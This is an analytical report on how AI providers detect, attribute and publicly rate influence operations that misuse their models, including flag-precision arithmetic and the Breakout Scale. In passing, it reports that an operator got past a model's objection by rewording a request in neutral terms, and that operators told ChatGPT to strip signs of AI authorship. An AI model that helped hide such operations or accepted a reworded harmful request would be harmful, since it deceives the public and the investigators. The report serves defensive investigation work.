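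Next, investigators search for the model's output in public. This is easiest when the operator publishes it unchanged, as with a post by Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly. Headlines in RIA Novosti differed slightly from Claude's versions. Investigators can also match images. In June 2026, OpenAI published an original picture of a data centre alongside an AI-edited version posted on X by an account that was probably fake. In Bangladesh, the operator turned Claude's stories into audio and video. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but couldn't identify which channels had published all of the output.

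A match between the model's output and a public post shows that the model's text reached the public, but not that the person who wrote the prompt controls the account that posted it. A failed search does not show that the text went unused, because the operator may have posted it in a closed group.

The provider then bans the accounts, which can also affect the operation's activity on other services. After OpenAI cut off the operation it called "A2Z" in June 2024, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting through the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. Other operators come back. The Russians behind "Stop News" did, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that they also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. A ban also stops the provider from observing the operation, so an investigator who bans the accounts on the first day may never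 learn who was paying for it.

Anthropic built new automatic checks after the Central African, French, Bangladeshi and Kenyan cases, based on how each operator had behaved. It expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again with new accounts. Such checks should be good at catching the same people and their imitators, but they are less effective against operations that work differently. A provider can therefore get better at finding familiar operations while still missing others, and outsiders need a separate way to estimate how many it misses.

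### The grey zone

OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or part of an abuse, depending on context. Its examples are translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. The company says such requests make up a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees.

In the Chinese operation described in OpenAI's June 2026 report, users made many routine requests. They asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, put X or YouTube links in front of them, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. A junior employee at a market research firm might ask for the same things. The Kenyan operator used one template, word for word, both to promote retail brands and to praise the energy minister.

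In the port campaign described earlier, a request to translate an article about harbour fees would not suggest an operation by itself. Even the request for residents' complaints that don't appear to share an author could come from a novelist or someone testing a comment filter. The two requests together would look more suspicious, and the evidence would be strong once the complaints appeared on a social network under forty different names.

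This is why OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. The same problem limits what a model can prevent by refusing requests. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. It also objected to the political weighting in the scheme for scoring staff, but the user renamed the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. A reworded request may look acceptable to a system that assesses it on its own, but an investigator who can see the earlier refusal will read it differently.

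One drawback of looking for patterns is that the provider has to keep conversations for some time and compare those of different customers. Nearly all of the people whose conversations it compares will have nothing to do with influence operations.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Influence operators are probably a tiny fraction of a large provider's users, so even a good automatic check is unreliable. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on the share of accounts that belong to operators (p), the share of those accounts that it flags (r), and the share of innocent accounts that it flags (f).

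Precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a provider has ten million accounts and one in 100,000, or 100 in total, belongs to an influence operator. A check that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other accounts would produce 90 correct flags and almost 100,000 false ones, so about 0.09% of its flags would be right. If the provider could reduce false flags to one in 100,000 innocent accounts, about 47% would be right.

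| Illustrative search | Accounts searched | Operators' accounts | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false flags, all accounts | 10,000,000 | 100 | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 false flags, all accounts | 10,000,000 | 100 | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1% false flags, after a tip | 1,000 | 5 | 4 or 5 | about 10 | 31% |

At ten minutes per flag, one person working full time would need more than eight years to review the flags from the first search and less than a week to review those from the second. The third search uses the same crude check as the first, but a tip has narrowed the search to 1,000 accounts, five of which belong to operators. Nearly a third of its flags are correct. In this example, a good tip improves precision almost as much as a thousandfold cut in the false-flag rate.

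Operators who use many accounts give the provider many chances to find them. A very cautious automated check that catches only 10% of operators' accounts would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 29, if catching one account didn't affect the chance of catching another. An investigator could then look for the rest by hand. Real accounts that run the same program aren't independent, so the true chance could be much lower, and the check would still miss nine in ten operators who use a single account. Still, a provider with good investigators should probably worry more about flagging legitimate accounts by mistake than about catching every operator's account automatically.

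A person should therefore also review a flag before anyone loses an account. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic took no automatic action based solely on Clio's groups, partly because the groups could include innocent users. A small number of authorised staff reviewed suspicious groups and, where necessary, the conversations in them.

For the same reason, a general legal duty to search for influence operations could do harm, apart from the legal limits on forcing a company to search its customers' messages. If a regulator punished providers for the operations they missed but ignored the people they wrongly flagged, companies would be safest flagging many people. A duty to follow up credible tips and have staff review flags would fit the arithmetic better.

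### Privacy and mistaken bans

Anthropic protects users' privacy much more strongly when it uses Clio for research than for enforcement. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company promises that the research use gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses specific individuals. It has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and it let three outside institutions run studies with it in 2026. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for enforcement, the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results to individual accounts. They need to identify the accounts in order to ban them. But users who know only the research promise may think that nobody will read what they write.

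Reviewers may read very personal information. In a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. If reviewers opened one conversation for each false flag in the first search above, and those conversations were typical, they would see identifying details in about 10,000 conversations from people who had done nothing wrong. Summaries reduce this exposure but don't remove it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on invented medical chats that Clio's summaries can leak private details.

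Customers who refuse all storage avoid most of this, and the provider loses the patterns it needs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore introduced its 30-day storage rule, starting with Fable 5. In August 2026, Axios contrasted this rule with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was then testing with early customers.

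Anthropic's compromise, announced in September, lets a business keep the records in its own cloud storage while Anthropic's software scans them. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to see the text. This makes sense for a bank worried about stolen passwords, but it's much less useful against a marketing firm that runs influence operations, since the alert would go to the firm itself. The signals Anthropic lists also cover only hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials, not influence operations. The loss in detection may be small if nearly all the customers are banks and hospitals. It would be larger if they included software companies that resell access to thousands of users, because the reseller would have to decide whether to investigate a paying customer.

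People whose honest work resembles an operator's are most at risk of being flagged by mistake. A translator may turn the same political text into six languages in one day. Campaign staff ask for dozens of versions of one message, and an activist in exile may write about their home government under a false name. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so anyone there who uses Claude has to hide their location, whether they work for a propaganda institute or are trying to avoid arrest.

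Anthropic's experience before the 2024 American election shows how easily such a search can pick up people who aren't running covert operations. The company had Claude select conversations that related even loosely to American politics, sorted them with Clio and reviewed the results for unknown threats. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules prohibited this at the time, but breaking them doesn't show that the users were hiding who they were, so counting this activity as influence operations would have been wrong.

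Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often they wrongly ban people for influence operations. The nearest figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which covers violations of every kind. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but fewer than 4% of bans led to an appeal. Many of the users who didn't appeal were presumably spammers who opened new accounts. Some may have had good grounds for appeal but a reason to keep quiet, such as dissidents who would rather lose an account than reveal their identity to a foreign company.

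## How an operation is attributed and its reach rated

Once a provider has mapped a cluster of accounts, it has to judge who is behind them and how far their material has spread. Other people tend to state both judgements more firmly when they repeat them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two operations, "Dark Clark" from Russia and "Bogus Bylines" from Iran, and didn't attribute either to a specific government body. The Jerusalem Post nevertheless blamed Iran itself in its headline, *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists*. The summary of Dubrovsky's *“Темная Кларк” Кремля* (the Kremlin's "Dark Clark") on Radio Svoboda credited Russia's special services with inventing the persona after whom OpenAI named the operation.

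### Where, who, for whom and in whose interest

A phrase like "a Russian operation" can mean that the accounts are in Russia, that Russians operate them, that the Russian state pays for or directs the work, or that the content serves Russian interests. An investigator can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others. In the port campaign described earlier, the marketing firm might be based in a third country while the ministry pays. The posts would also benefit a local shipping company that stood to lose from the lease and had never heard of the firm or the ministry.

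A provider infers where operators are from network addresses, phone numbers and the language of the prompts. Antoniuk reports that the Dark Clark operators mostly wrote in Russian and the Bogus Bylines operators in Persian, and that both used VPNs. Language alone is weak evidence. The Iranian exile movement in Anthropic's September 2026 report also worked mainly in Persian but opposes the government in Tehran.

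To identify who runs the accounts, investigators need evidence linking the accounts to a person or organisation, such as a hosting account or an employer's documents. In the exile case, Anthropic found that at least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of the movement's political wing.

Providers have a harder time finding evidence of who pays or gives orders, because contracts and payments rarely pass through a chatbot. The exiles mentioned a contract and sent drafts to a committee for approval. Anthropic thought the operation was probably directed centrally but couldn't verify how much control there was.

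Anyone can work out whose interests the content serves by reading it, so this claim is the easiest to support and the least useful for assigning responsibility. The fake news from Bangladesh favoured the Awami League, which had lost power, and some of it also served India's interests. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work, and no evidence that any state had.

| Operation | Location of the accounts | Operator | Who paid or directed | Interests served |
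|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Apparently Russia | Unnamed Russian speakers | Not established | Russia's, against Ukraine |
| Bogus Bylines | Apparently Iran | Unnamed, possibly a firm for hire | Not established | Apparently Iran's |
| Three Iranian institutions | Iran | Their staff, or people acting for them | The institutions | The Iranian state's |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Not published | One unnamed person | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with high confidence | The UAE government's |
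| LKM Company | Apparently France | An advertising agency | Unknown clients | Partly the Congolese government's |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Gaibandha District | One man | No evidence of party or state direction | The Awami League's |

### What "high confidence" means

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the accounts promoting the fake Burke Institute "very likely" originated in Russia. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) described the accounts it covered as only "potentially affiliated" with an operation from China. A later cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", spread a similar smear of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., but OpenAI called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

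American intelligence agencies have a common standard for expressing likelihood and confidence, Intelligence Community Directive 203. It defines "very likely" as a probability of 80 to 95 per cent and treats confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence. The AI companies' case studies use the same vocabulary without the percentages, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's "very likely" is a stronger claim than Anthropic's "high confidence".

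A single confidence level for a whole attribution can also mislead, because doubt accumulates when one claim depends on another. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that the accounts are in a certain country. If they are, the investigator is 80% sure that a particular firm runs them, and if that is also true, 70% sure that the government hired the firm. The chance that all three claims are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

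Anthropic's September report separated two claims about a surveillance operation. It described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government, but had only "low confidence" that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than part of the agency itself. More attributions should separate an operation's alignment from the identity of its operator.

### Two attributions to governments

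The people in Anthropic's Iranian case registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. One operation worked in or for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry. Another ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad for a provincial propaganda office, and the third belonged to the Bina Cultural Observatory. Documents carried the institutions' branding in their footers. Anthropic also checked the people against public sources, and account records helped it link the Bina operation to a director-level official there.

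Anyone can copy a logo or claim a job in a chat, but inventing the work that went with them would take far more effort. That work included a nine-part plan for influence abroad and the organisation of a Supreme Leader's funeral. The match with public records makes invention even less likely. Anthropic says each person worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, which could mean an official or an outside contractor. The evidence therefore supports a state-linked operation more firmly than it supports the claim that state employees did all the work.

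The UAE case rests on different evidence. A single user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Over hundreds of sessions, Claude received a master file that described its mission as dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real human rights organisation, and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament as well as journalists. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE.

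Anthropic linked this operation "with high confidence" to UAE government officials. It says that the master file named senior officials as the intended recipients and that the user funded the network of accounts. But the list of recipients shows only whom the user wanted to reach. A consultant hoping for a contract or an employee trying to impress superiors could have written the same list. The user's funding of the accounts also doesn't show where the money came from. Anthropic titled the case as an operation "directed by" UAE officials, but the evidence it published better supports "prepared for" them. It may have stronger evidence that it chose not to publish.

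### Planted clues and hidden clients

Operators can also plant false evidence. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained traces pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An influence operator could mislead investigators more easily, by writing prompts in another language or mentioning a fictitious employer. Operators have more reason to try this now that providers publish what they read in prompts.

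Investigators can give more weight to clues that the operator tried to remove. The users in the Burke Institute case told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian, but the institute's website still called Germany's governing coalition by a Slavic word. Carelessness is a simpler explanation than deception, though a very careful deceiver could stage both the mistake and the attempt to hide such signs. It is also harder to fake clues in several places, such as payment records, public registers and the text of the prompts, than in just one.

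A provider can learn more about the clients of some hired firms than of others. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on a Chinese technology company that was working for provincial-level government clients, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues*. Anthropic could not determine what type of client was behind the French agency LKM. LKM's 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly took the Congolese government's side, but the agency also rewrote the same stories from opposite political positions for different audiences, so its content was weak evidence of who was paying.

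Attribution is also difficult when an operation hires people who don't know its purpose, as Dark Clark did. Its operators used a fake persona, "Mia Clark", to control a supposed research centre, hire researchers and pay their salaries. An investigator who traced the centre's articles to their authors would have found real people in Latin America working in good faith.

OpenAI suspected a link between Dark Clark and Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence business. Johnson reports that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) explains that they also claimed credit for work that others had already traced to Politology, including an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI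 couldn't determine whether the operators belonged to Politology or were taking credit for a rival's work.

Anthropic went further with its Central African case. It linked the Russian speaker in Bangui to Politology and called the operation "state-directed", because Politology had reportedly come under the control of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service in late 2023. Lautman describes leaked documents, published by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, that support that report. The attribution to the Russian state still depends on both the takeover and what Anthropic found in the user's account.

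### The Breakout Scale

In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed a way to compare operations while they are still running. The Brookings Institution published it before he joined OpenAI. The scale depends on two terms. An "insertion point" is where the operators first place their material, and a "breakout" happens when the material spreads organically from there into a new community.

| Category | Requirement | One of Nimmo's examples |
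|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and faded within hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without | A pro-Chinese spam network on three platforms that got reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on several | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
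| Four | Mainstream media carry the material | A false story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify it | Donald Trump's claim in 2016 that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which its chairwoman resigned |

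Posting on many platforms doesn't by itself lift an operation above Category Two, however many accounts it uses. Nimmo thought operations seldom ended in Category Three, because a story that spreads on several platforms soon attracts journalists. Press coverage counts even when hostile, since a debunking can introduce a claim to people who would otherwise have missed it. A rating applies to one moment, so an operation's rating can rise and later fall.

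OpenAI applied the breakout rule when it corrected one of its own ratings. In October 2024 it put "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add articles to the sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two a year later.

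### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five. It had never before disrupted an operation above Category Four. Several of the operation's fakes drew public responses. In March 2026, Lupa Media fact-checked a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

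The evidence that best fits Category Five comes from Peru. The operators told their superiors that they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. Bot Mutiny notes that some of them included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Nimmo's broad definition of a celebrity covers politicians, so that reaction can count as Category Five.

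However, the rating is fairly uncertain. Fact-checks by news organisations would put the operation in Category Four, and raising it to Five depends heavily on how one treats politicians' reactions and official denials. According to Lautman, the operators also reported that some schools had held the events and sent back photographs. If that is true, forged emails caused people to act, which is arguably enough for Category Six. But OpenAI said it could not take the operators' reports "at face value", so this claim is a poor basis for a higher rating.

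OpenAI rated the two parts of Bogus Bylines separately. It put the operators' batches of social media comments, which drew few reactions, in Category Two. The operators also used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen online outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and OpenAI put this part in Category Four. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, although Antoniuk doesn't report how many of them saw an article.

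The outlets differed in how much they checked. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Staff don't review posts there before publication, so an article in that section is more like a social media post than a piece an editor chose to publish. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper also published a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", which is better evidence of a breakout.

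Nimmo's original paper defines traditional media more strictly than OpenAI did in counting "almost 100 articles". In a footnote, he limits the term to newspapers, broadcasters and others that don't mainly publish online, and requires the material to appear in their main form of publication. Most of the outlets OpenAI counted would probably fail that test, though the Florida column would pass if it ran in print. The definition needs updating because many serious news organisations now publish only online, but OpenAI's readers should know that the rating of Four depends on a looser reading.

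Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that another invented journalist, "Michael Harrison", had already been exposed in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The operation was still placing articles seven months later, but the scale has no way to record that persistence.

Paid articles are also hard to rate. Some Latin American news sites published articles by the Chinese operation "Sponsored Discontent" on the day its operators generated them, and OpenAI found one marked "sponsored". A paid article reaches a newspaper's readers, but not through organic spread. By Nimmo's definition, the purchase should therefore count as an insertion point, and only what other people then do with the article should count as a breakout.

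### Anthropic's ratings against the original definitions

Anthropic says the scale measures "cross-platform migration and reach". This summary leaves out the requirement that material break out on several platforms to qualify for Category Three, and that omission may explain some of Anthropic's ratings.

| Case, September 2026 | Anthropic's rating | Published evidence of spread | Rating the 2020 definitions suggest |
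|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| LKM Company | Two | Its own websites and accounts | Two |
| Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, no breakout | Two |
| Iranian exile movement | Two | Its own media and supporting accounts | Two |
| Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several channels, no wider audience | Two |
| Three Iranian institutions | Three | Aligned channels and paid campaigns | Two |
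| UAE | Three | Fake accounts on several platforms | Two |
| Central African Republic | Four | Daily radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four, if the outlets were independent |
| Russian state media | None | State channels and outlets that repeated their stories | Unclear |

The Bangladesh rating is the hardest to defend. Anthropic found no evidence that the matching videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, which is almost exactly the definition of Category Two. The rating could still be right if unrelated people ran some of the channels and had picked up the videos on their own, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

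The two other ratings of Three have similar problems. Anthropic saw Iranian material on channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, and the operators had paid for campaigns on more than 100 channels. Friendly channels and paid posts are weak evidence of organic spread. Anthropic supports the UAE rating only by noting that the activity ran across several platforms. By comparison, OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the "lower end" of Three because it saw some signs of breakout to real audiences.

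If all three operations belong in Category Two, Anthropic's eight ratings become one in Category One, six in Category Two and one in Category Four. These ratings would fit Nimmo's expectation that operations either stay in the low categories or move quickly through Category Three, but they would also make the operations look less successful than the published ratings do.

The cases that used broadcasters are difficult to compare. The Iranian exile movement had its own television and radio, and Anthropic rated its operation Two because the material stayed within the movement's own media. The Central African operation used a radio station that Wagner had created, and Anthropic rated it Four. Broadcasting on one's own station shouldn't count as a breakout, so only the local news outlets that also carried the material can justify the Four. Anthropic didn't rate the Russian state-media writers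 at all, although RT, Russia's international broadcaster, has a far larger audience than any fake account in the report.

### What a category leaves out

The scale measures how far material travels. Nimmo stated that investigators of a live operation can't practically measure whether it changes anyone's mind. They would need polls before, during and after the campaign, and a way to separate its effect from everything else people had heard. He preferred breakouts to raw view counts for the same reason. The estimate that 126 million Facebook users could have seen Russian content between 2015 and 2017 showed the operation's size but not its effect.

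An operation can be rated in a high category and still have little effect. Nimmo put the Russian operation that organised two opposing rallies in Houston in 2016 in Category Six because it told people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up, and nobody was hurt. A video with millions of views on one platform can't rise above Category Two, while a story in one small newspaper can reach Category Four.

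*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) criticizes the scale, pointing out that some operators don't want a large audience. In the Iranian exile case, Claude studied about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to imitate him in conversation with people he knew. Deceiving a few dozen people inside Iran could expose them to serious danger and still be rated a Two. The UAE operator's testimony was likewise meant for a room of diplomats. Anthropic says in its list of trends that someone delivered ghost-written testimony in a live session of the Human Rights Council, but says in the case study that it can't confirm any testimony reached its intended audience. For an operation like this, whether the testimony was delivered matters more than how many platforms the fake accounts used.

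Operators' own reports describe goals and results that outsiders can't see, but operators exaggerate to please their superiors, so investigators can use the reports only as leads. If operators claim credit for a newspaper article, investigators can easily look it up, and a draft in the provider's records from before publication would show that the operators helped produce it. Neither method can check a claim to have turned voters against Ukraine, and the operation's category on the scale doesn't make that claim more believable.

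## What to publish, whom to tell and when

A ban stops only the work that passes through the provider's own model. Anthropic found that the man behind the Bangladeshi fake news had a second script that scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. Finished videos could therefore have kept appearing for weeks after he lost his Claude accounts. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, found part of the "Nine–emdash Line" network still posting on X after OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind it.

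After a ban, a provider should warn the people whom the operators targeted or impersonated, alert the companies that can remove the material, inform a public authority, publish its findings and watch for the operators' return. It can usually send the warnings and alerts within a day or two, because it doesn't have to finish attributing the operation first.

### What each audience can use

In the Iranian exile case, operators posing as real people sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. They also used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. The UAE operator kept files on members of the European Parliament and on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent human rights experts) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic doesn't mention warning any of these people, though it may have done so privately.

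Such a warning can be short. An activist needs to know that someone copied his account, roughly when, and which contacts heard from the impostor. He can act on that without knowing who was responsible. Delivering the warning is harder, because an email from an unfamiliar American company looks like phishing, and in Iran it could endanger the recipient if the police searched their phone. A provider would often do better to go through an organisation the target already trusts, such as Access Now, a campaign group that runs a digital security helpline for activists and journalists.

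Scholars and institutions are easier to reach. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the fake Burke Institute listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute. Emailing the listed scholars before publication would have warned them, and their answers would have strengthened OpenAI's case.

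Distribution platforms need account names, domains, posting times and the exact text to search their own records for related accounts. Meta disrupted activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing what OpenAI had shared about the Burke Institute. Brandt adds that Meta found attempts to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites, which OpenAI had not mentioned. A provider can also identify connections that a platform can't see. Ben Nimmo told reporters that OpenAI could connect one Chinese operation's tweets to its articles on Latin American news sites only because it had seen the operators' use of AI (Axios, *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*).

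Other model providers need a description of the behaviour, such as the size of the batches, the wording of reused instructions and the order of the tasks, because they can do little with a list of X accounts. OpenAI credits Anthropic's detailed reporting for its discovery that the for-hire network of March 2025 was the same as its own "A2Z" case. Passing on users' names and email addresses is riskier, because one company's mistaken ban could then lock someone out of several services. A provider that receives them should check its own records before it bans anyone.

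A public authority can demand bank records, bring charges or impose sanctions, which no company can do. But the government of the targeted country isn't always a safe recipient. The Kenyan and Malaysian operations both favoured politicians in office. That doesn't prove that either government was involved, but a provider that reported to the government in such a case might alert whoever commissioned the operation. An electoral commission or an established research group may be a safer first contact.

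The public mainly needs the claim, the evidence for it and a clear account of what the provider doesn't know. Most readers have no use for hundreds of account names. Anthropic sensibly printed a sample of the LKM network's 70 sites and made the full list available separately.

### Early or late

Publishing early gives people time to use the information. Anthropic described the fabricated pre-election claims about Moldova's president a year after the vote, too late for voters to use the warning. It published the Kenyan case well before the 2027 election. OpenAI's October report came out on 8 October 2026, the same month as the Iranian operation's latest known articles and less than four weeks before the American midterm elections.

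Governments have tried early warnings too. Barnes, a *New York Times* reporter, describes regular briefings by American intelligence officials during the 2024 campaign, including warnings about Russian videos with false claims of damaged ballots and illegal voting. *Trump Dismantled The Government Fight Against Foreign Influence*, by the blogger adamfoxie (2025), reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research organisation in Washington, credited the government's effort with blunting foreign influence. The claim is plausible but hard to establish, since nobody can observe the same election without the warnings.

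One drawback of publishing is that operators read the reports too and can change their methods. The French agency VIGINUM found that "Stop News" used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta wrote about it. OpenAI also caught a scam network telling ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, after months of online discussion about whether they are a sign of AI writing. A provider can limit this problem by sharing its most useful detection signals with other companies and leaving them out of the public report.

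Publication can also end an investigation too soon. If the provider is close to learning who pays a firm, it may be worth waiting a few more weeks, provided that the platforms are already removing the accounts. But an unfinished investigation is a poor reason to wait six months, and a provider that delays should set an end date.

Reporting on a small operation may give it a bigger audience than it ever had. A newspaper that reprinted images from "Newstop Africa", which had 172 followers on X, could easily show them to a hundred times as many people. For operations of this size, the provider should alert the platforms at once but can wait until its next regular report to inform the public. That report should describe the false claims without reproducing the posts.

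The hardest decisions come just before a vote. Suppose the provider discovers the port campaign ten days before a referendum on the lease. If it stays silent, forty fake residents will keep arguing with real ones, but naming the neighbouring ministry on weak evidence could discredit every honest opponent of the lease. The provider should publish that the residents are fake, which it can prove, and withhold the ministry's name until it has evidence of who paid.

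The 2020 American election shows how suspicion of a foreign operation can do harm. Three weeks before the vote, Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, a decision its chief executive later called a mistake. The *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, alleges that officials had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story, but it includes no evidence for this. The block did happen, though, and it is a good reason to distinguish between saying that something resembles a foreign operation and saying that it is one.

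Publishing regularly would give companies less discretion over when to report. Brandt wants AI companies to make their threat reporting routine, as social media companies did. The Brennan Center, in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), calls for regular reports detailing each campaign's scale and the steps taken against it. If a company published on the same day every month, a report shortly before an election would look less like a political choice. It could still report urgent cases sooner.

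A provider's work continues after it publishes. In October 2024, OpenAI listed four "Stop News" domains and shared indicators with authorities and distribution platforms. A year later, the operators were still using the Newstop Africa website. When an operator returns, the provider should use the same name for the operation, explain what has changed and correct its earlier mistakes, as OpenAI did for "Stop News".

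### Whom to name

A provider should say that a government ran or funded an operation only when it has evidence of that specific role, not merely because the content served that government's interests.

Companies that sell covert influence have less claim to anonymity, because potential clients, platforms and other suppliers have good reason to know who they are. Anthropic named both LKM Company and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, but its case studies include no reply from either. By the time a provider publishes, it has usually banned the accounts and preserved the evidence, so it loses little by sending the firm a summary of the allegations and giving it a week to respond. The provider can skip this step if the notice would put someone in danger or let the operator destroy evidence elsewhere.

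A right of reply is useful even when the reply is poor. The Burke Institute answered after publication, disputing *Le Monde*'s coverage of OpenAI's findings. Brandt points out that no individual signed the statement and that it didn't address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner institution. Readers should be able to find the reply next to the accusation and judge it for themselves.

Private people need more protection. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI said the researchers hired by "Dark Clark" appeared to have worked in good faith. OpenAI was right to say this, because naming their employer exposed them to suspicion. OpenAI also left out the names of several people in Israel who may have represented the Burke Institute, since it couldn't determine how they were connected to the Russian operators.

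Leaving out a name doesn't always make someone anonymous. Few people fit the description "former Sputnik Moldova editor-in-chief" in Anthropic's report. That description is justified because the person held a senior post at a state outlet and the post is part of the evidence. Anthropic also published the Kenyan operator's marketing alias while acknowledging that it didn't know who was behind it, which is harder to justify. The operator promoted retail brands under the same alias, and a marketer wrongly matched to it could lose their livelihood.

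Providers should apply the same standard when the government is an ally, a customer or their own. Anthropic's UAE case implicated officials of a close American partner. OpenAI would have had more to lose by publishing it, because MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invested in the company in 2024, and OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi the following year. Meta set a precedent for naming a company's own government in 2022, when it linked a network of fake accounts to people associated with the American military.

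A provider in that position should keep the staff who manage the government relationship out of the decision and have someone outside the company review the evidence. It also shouldn't give the first copy to the agency under suspicion. If the law forbids publication, the provider should at least include the case in its annual total where it can.

### Which public bodies still receive reports

Until 2025, an American company that found a foreign influence operation could contact several specialised federal offices. Most of them have since closed or shrunk. According to Lawfare, Congress let funding lapse in December 2024 for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. The department closed the center's successor in April 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the decision as a defence of free speech, according to ASIS International.

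In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had occasionally passed information to social media platforms. The same month, according to the Daily Herald, the Department of Homeland Security put on leave at least seven people who worked against foreign disinformation at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also helps states protect their elections.

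That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that her office (ODNI) would scale back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and move the core functions elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, called the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign influence operations. ODNI argued that the center was redundant because staff at the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already did this work. It also accused the center and its predecessors of helping to suppress free speech. ODNI expected to save at least $7 million a year from the change, about 1% of what it hoped to save from the whole reorganisation.

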